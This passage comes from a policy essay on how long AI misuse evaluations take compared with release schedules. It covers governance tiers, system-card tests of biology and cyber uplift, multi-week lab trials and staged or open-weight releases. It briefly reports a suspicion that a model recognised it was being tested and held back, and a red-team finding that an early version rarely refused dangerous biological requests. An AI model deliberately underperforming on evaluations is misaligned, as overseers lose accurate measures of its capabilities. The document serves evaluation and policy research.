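The exemption also covers only information, not a diagnosis of one user's failed attempt. The help may include more exempt general facts early in a project and more responses to the user's own problems later. Someone who looks only at the first conversation could therefore overestimate how much of the help is exempt.

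OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets its threshold differently. In biology, a model that collects public information, gives step-by-step procedures or helps with common failures belongs in Tier 1, where OpenAI sees little added danger. Tier 2 begins when the help resembles talking to an expert, would be difficult for a non-specialist to find online or in manuals, and makes troubleshooting succeed. Asking whether help is difficult to find is much closer to the causal question of whether the model made a difference than asking whether it is public. But an evaluator can only judge whether troubleshooting help works after someone has run into a problem, which may take weeks.

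For cyberattacks, even Tier 1, the lowest tier, includes substantial technical help with an attack already under way, as long as it uses known methods. It also includes advice that lets attackers continue for longer. The clerk's six weeks of help would probably fall into this tier, so a model with a Tier 1 result could still contribute to serious harm.

### What the newest system cards test

A *system card* is a developer's report on how it tested a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It still applied the existing thresholds to these models, and rated both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry.

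Many of the biological tests still consist of separate questions. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61% on difficult virology questions, compared with about 22% for experts. It scored roughly three percentage points higher on those questions than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but lower on a molecular biology test. The scores exclude questions the model refused to answer, so they measure its ability rather than the help an ordinary user would get.

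*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in the card that covers a much longer project. The research company Sequitur asked Astra to plan and run a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. Astra had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, without guidance after the start. OpenAI says it does not yet know what result would indicate a worrying degree of uplift.

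This is a useful test of whether errors build up over a long project. But the simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, and the model did the work itself. The simulation could not show whether a novice would follow advice correctly or keep going after a failure. SecureBio's tests did not follow a novice through a project either.

The results also conflict. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi notes that Sequitur found large improvements over the previous model, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Two specialists in pandemic science, who used a version without safeguards, found Astra weak at inventing new biological threats. OpenAI also saw more signs that Astra recognised when it was being tested, and thezvi suspects that the model held back. That is possible, but the tests also measure different skills, which could explain much of the disagreement. If the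 model did hold back, longer tests alone would not correct the results.

In cybersecurity, the tests come much closer to a complete attack. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building an imitation of a company's network, which it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and a typical one took about 15 hours and cost $168. The institute tested a version without the public model's protections against use in cyberattacks, and regards the results as a minimum for what the model can do.

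OpenAI tested Astra on browser flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, no model solved the 15 hardest challenges or broke into a fully protected target.

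When a model does the work itself, the lag can become very short. The clerk worked alone for two months because the model only gave him advice. With an unprotected system that could carry out the attack, those two months might shrink to a day, and a 15-hour test would then cover most of the misuse chain. In biology, somebody still has to obtain materials and do physical work, so a short test leaves out much more.

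Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 also covers several kinds of biological test, including trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, expert red-teaming, long virology tasks and short computational ones. Anthropic could not rule out that the model provided enough uplift to require its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards, so it released the model with them. As with Astra, the developer took precautions because of uncertainty, without waiting for an attack.

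### Three weeks before release, eight weeks for a trial

Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site laboratory trial, writes in a post for METR that a careful trial can take many weeks, but a company often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out during the eight-week Active Site trial.

The testing period before GPT-6.2 Astra's release was too short for an eight-week trial. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. An eight-week trial started on the first day of access would have ended on 21 December, almost five weeks after the release, and recruiting and training participants would have delayed it further.

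Within three weeks, SecureBio found an important fault in an early version of the model. With the separate biological filters switched off, it refused only 2.1% of requests in a test where earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. The filters would still have blocked these requests for ordinary users, but a user might get around them, and OpenAI may switch them off for approved users. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Short tests are well suited to finding weak safeguards, but they cannot show how much a person would achieve after weeks of use.

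Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year, alongside the quick benchmarks run on each new model, to check whether the benchmarks are still a good guide to what people can do. He thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can organise such a trial, not money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for a leading set of virology questions and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but the trial took four people more than a year to set up and run.

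Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. If four companies split two trials a year at the same price, each would pay less than $1 million a year. Active Site's trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of success, so a trial that could do so would cost more. Righetti also warns that studies of expert teams would be harder to design and recruit for than studies of novices.

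Even with two trials a year, the result for a new model can take months. Suppose a new trial starts every 26 weeks and takes 12 weeks from the first session to the published result. For a model released at a random time, the next trial starts 13 weeks later on average, so the result comes after an average of 25 weeks. If a fault in the model's safeguards lets five people a week obtain dangerous help, about 125 people will have received it by then. For a model released just after a trial has started, the result takes 38 weeks, and about 190 people will have received the help.

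Righetti suggests a continuous trial for periods when developers need constant evidence. Researchers would keep recruiting participants and give them new models as developers release them. If participants could start as soon as a model came out, the wait in this example would fall to 12 weeks and the number of people to 60.

He also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because recent filters for dangerous content probably took months to develop. If a company waited for the result and then needed another 12 weeks to build the safeguards, 60 more people would get help in the meantime.

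### Releases that a developer cannot take back

Righetti's proposal, published by METR, requires that the developer be able to tighten its safeguards after release. He thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The proposal does not work if the possible harm is too great, the next trial is too far away, or the release cannot be reversed.

Users can keep running their copies of an open-weight model after the developer releases a new version, and they can remove its built-in safeguards. If a trial finds a serious danger six months after release, the developer can use that result when planning the next release but cannot recall the copies users already have.

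In the example with five people a week, a closed model helps 125 people in total if new safeguards stop all further help once the trial result is known. An open-weight model that keeps helping people at the same rate for two years helps 520. Without it, some of them might have switched to another model, so the open release may not have caused all the resulting harm. But the developer can't reduce the total after release, so the trial of an open-weight model should come first.

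Even with a closed model, the 125 people keep the help they have already received. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that misuse of models on company servers is a fairly small danger, because people would probably notice small attacks before large ones and the company could then withdraw the model. That works only if people notice the small attacks before someone preparing a large one has all the help they need.

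### Staged release and repeated evaluation

In a *staged release*, a developer gives a model to a small group before offering it more widely. OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the US government's request and continued testing before releasing them generally. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) for the full release is dated 9 July 2026.

Developers can also release a model widely but restrict its most dangerous uses. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI planned to let only a separately approved group use a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Anthropic and Google likewise reserve their most capable cyber configurations for vetted users. Such restrictions can also hinder defenders. Infobae reports that OpenAI acknowledges its stricter defaults for GPT-6.2 impede some legitimate research into software flaws.

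A staged release limits how many people could misuse a model while evaluators are still testing it. But the vetted partners who get early access are unlikely to include many attackers, so the absence of attacks during a preview is weak evidence of safety. If the preview lasts four weeks and the typical lag before harm is nine weeks, most of the harm would come after the preview even if an attacker did take part. The preview mainly gives evaluators more time, and it helps with long trials only if it lasts as long as they do.

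A separate reason to repeat evaluations is that the same model can become more useful after release. Users learn how to work with it, and other companies may spend months building tools for it. METR gives the example of the laboratory trial, where 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although images might have helped the models find mistakes in their work. Because of such gains, OpenAI treats a single test of a model's abilities as a lower limit. It also records foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its case for accepting the remaining risk.

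Some developers have already committed to a reporting schedule. Under the EU code, developers should update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. These intervals fit Righetti's proposal well, but a report that only repeats the benchmarks would provide no new evidence about what happens over weeks of use.

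Repeated evaluation is useful only if the developer can still act on the result. The developer of a closed model can restrict its riskiest functions for 12 weeks while a trial runs, then decide whether to open them. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first offer the model on its own servers for the same period, then keep the weights private if the trial finds a large uplift. Researchers who need the weights would have to wait those 12 weeks, and a competitor might publish an equally capable model in the meantime. The trial result would matter to that competitor too, but would come too late for it to act on.
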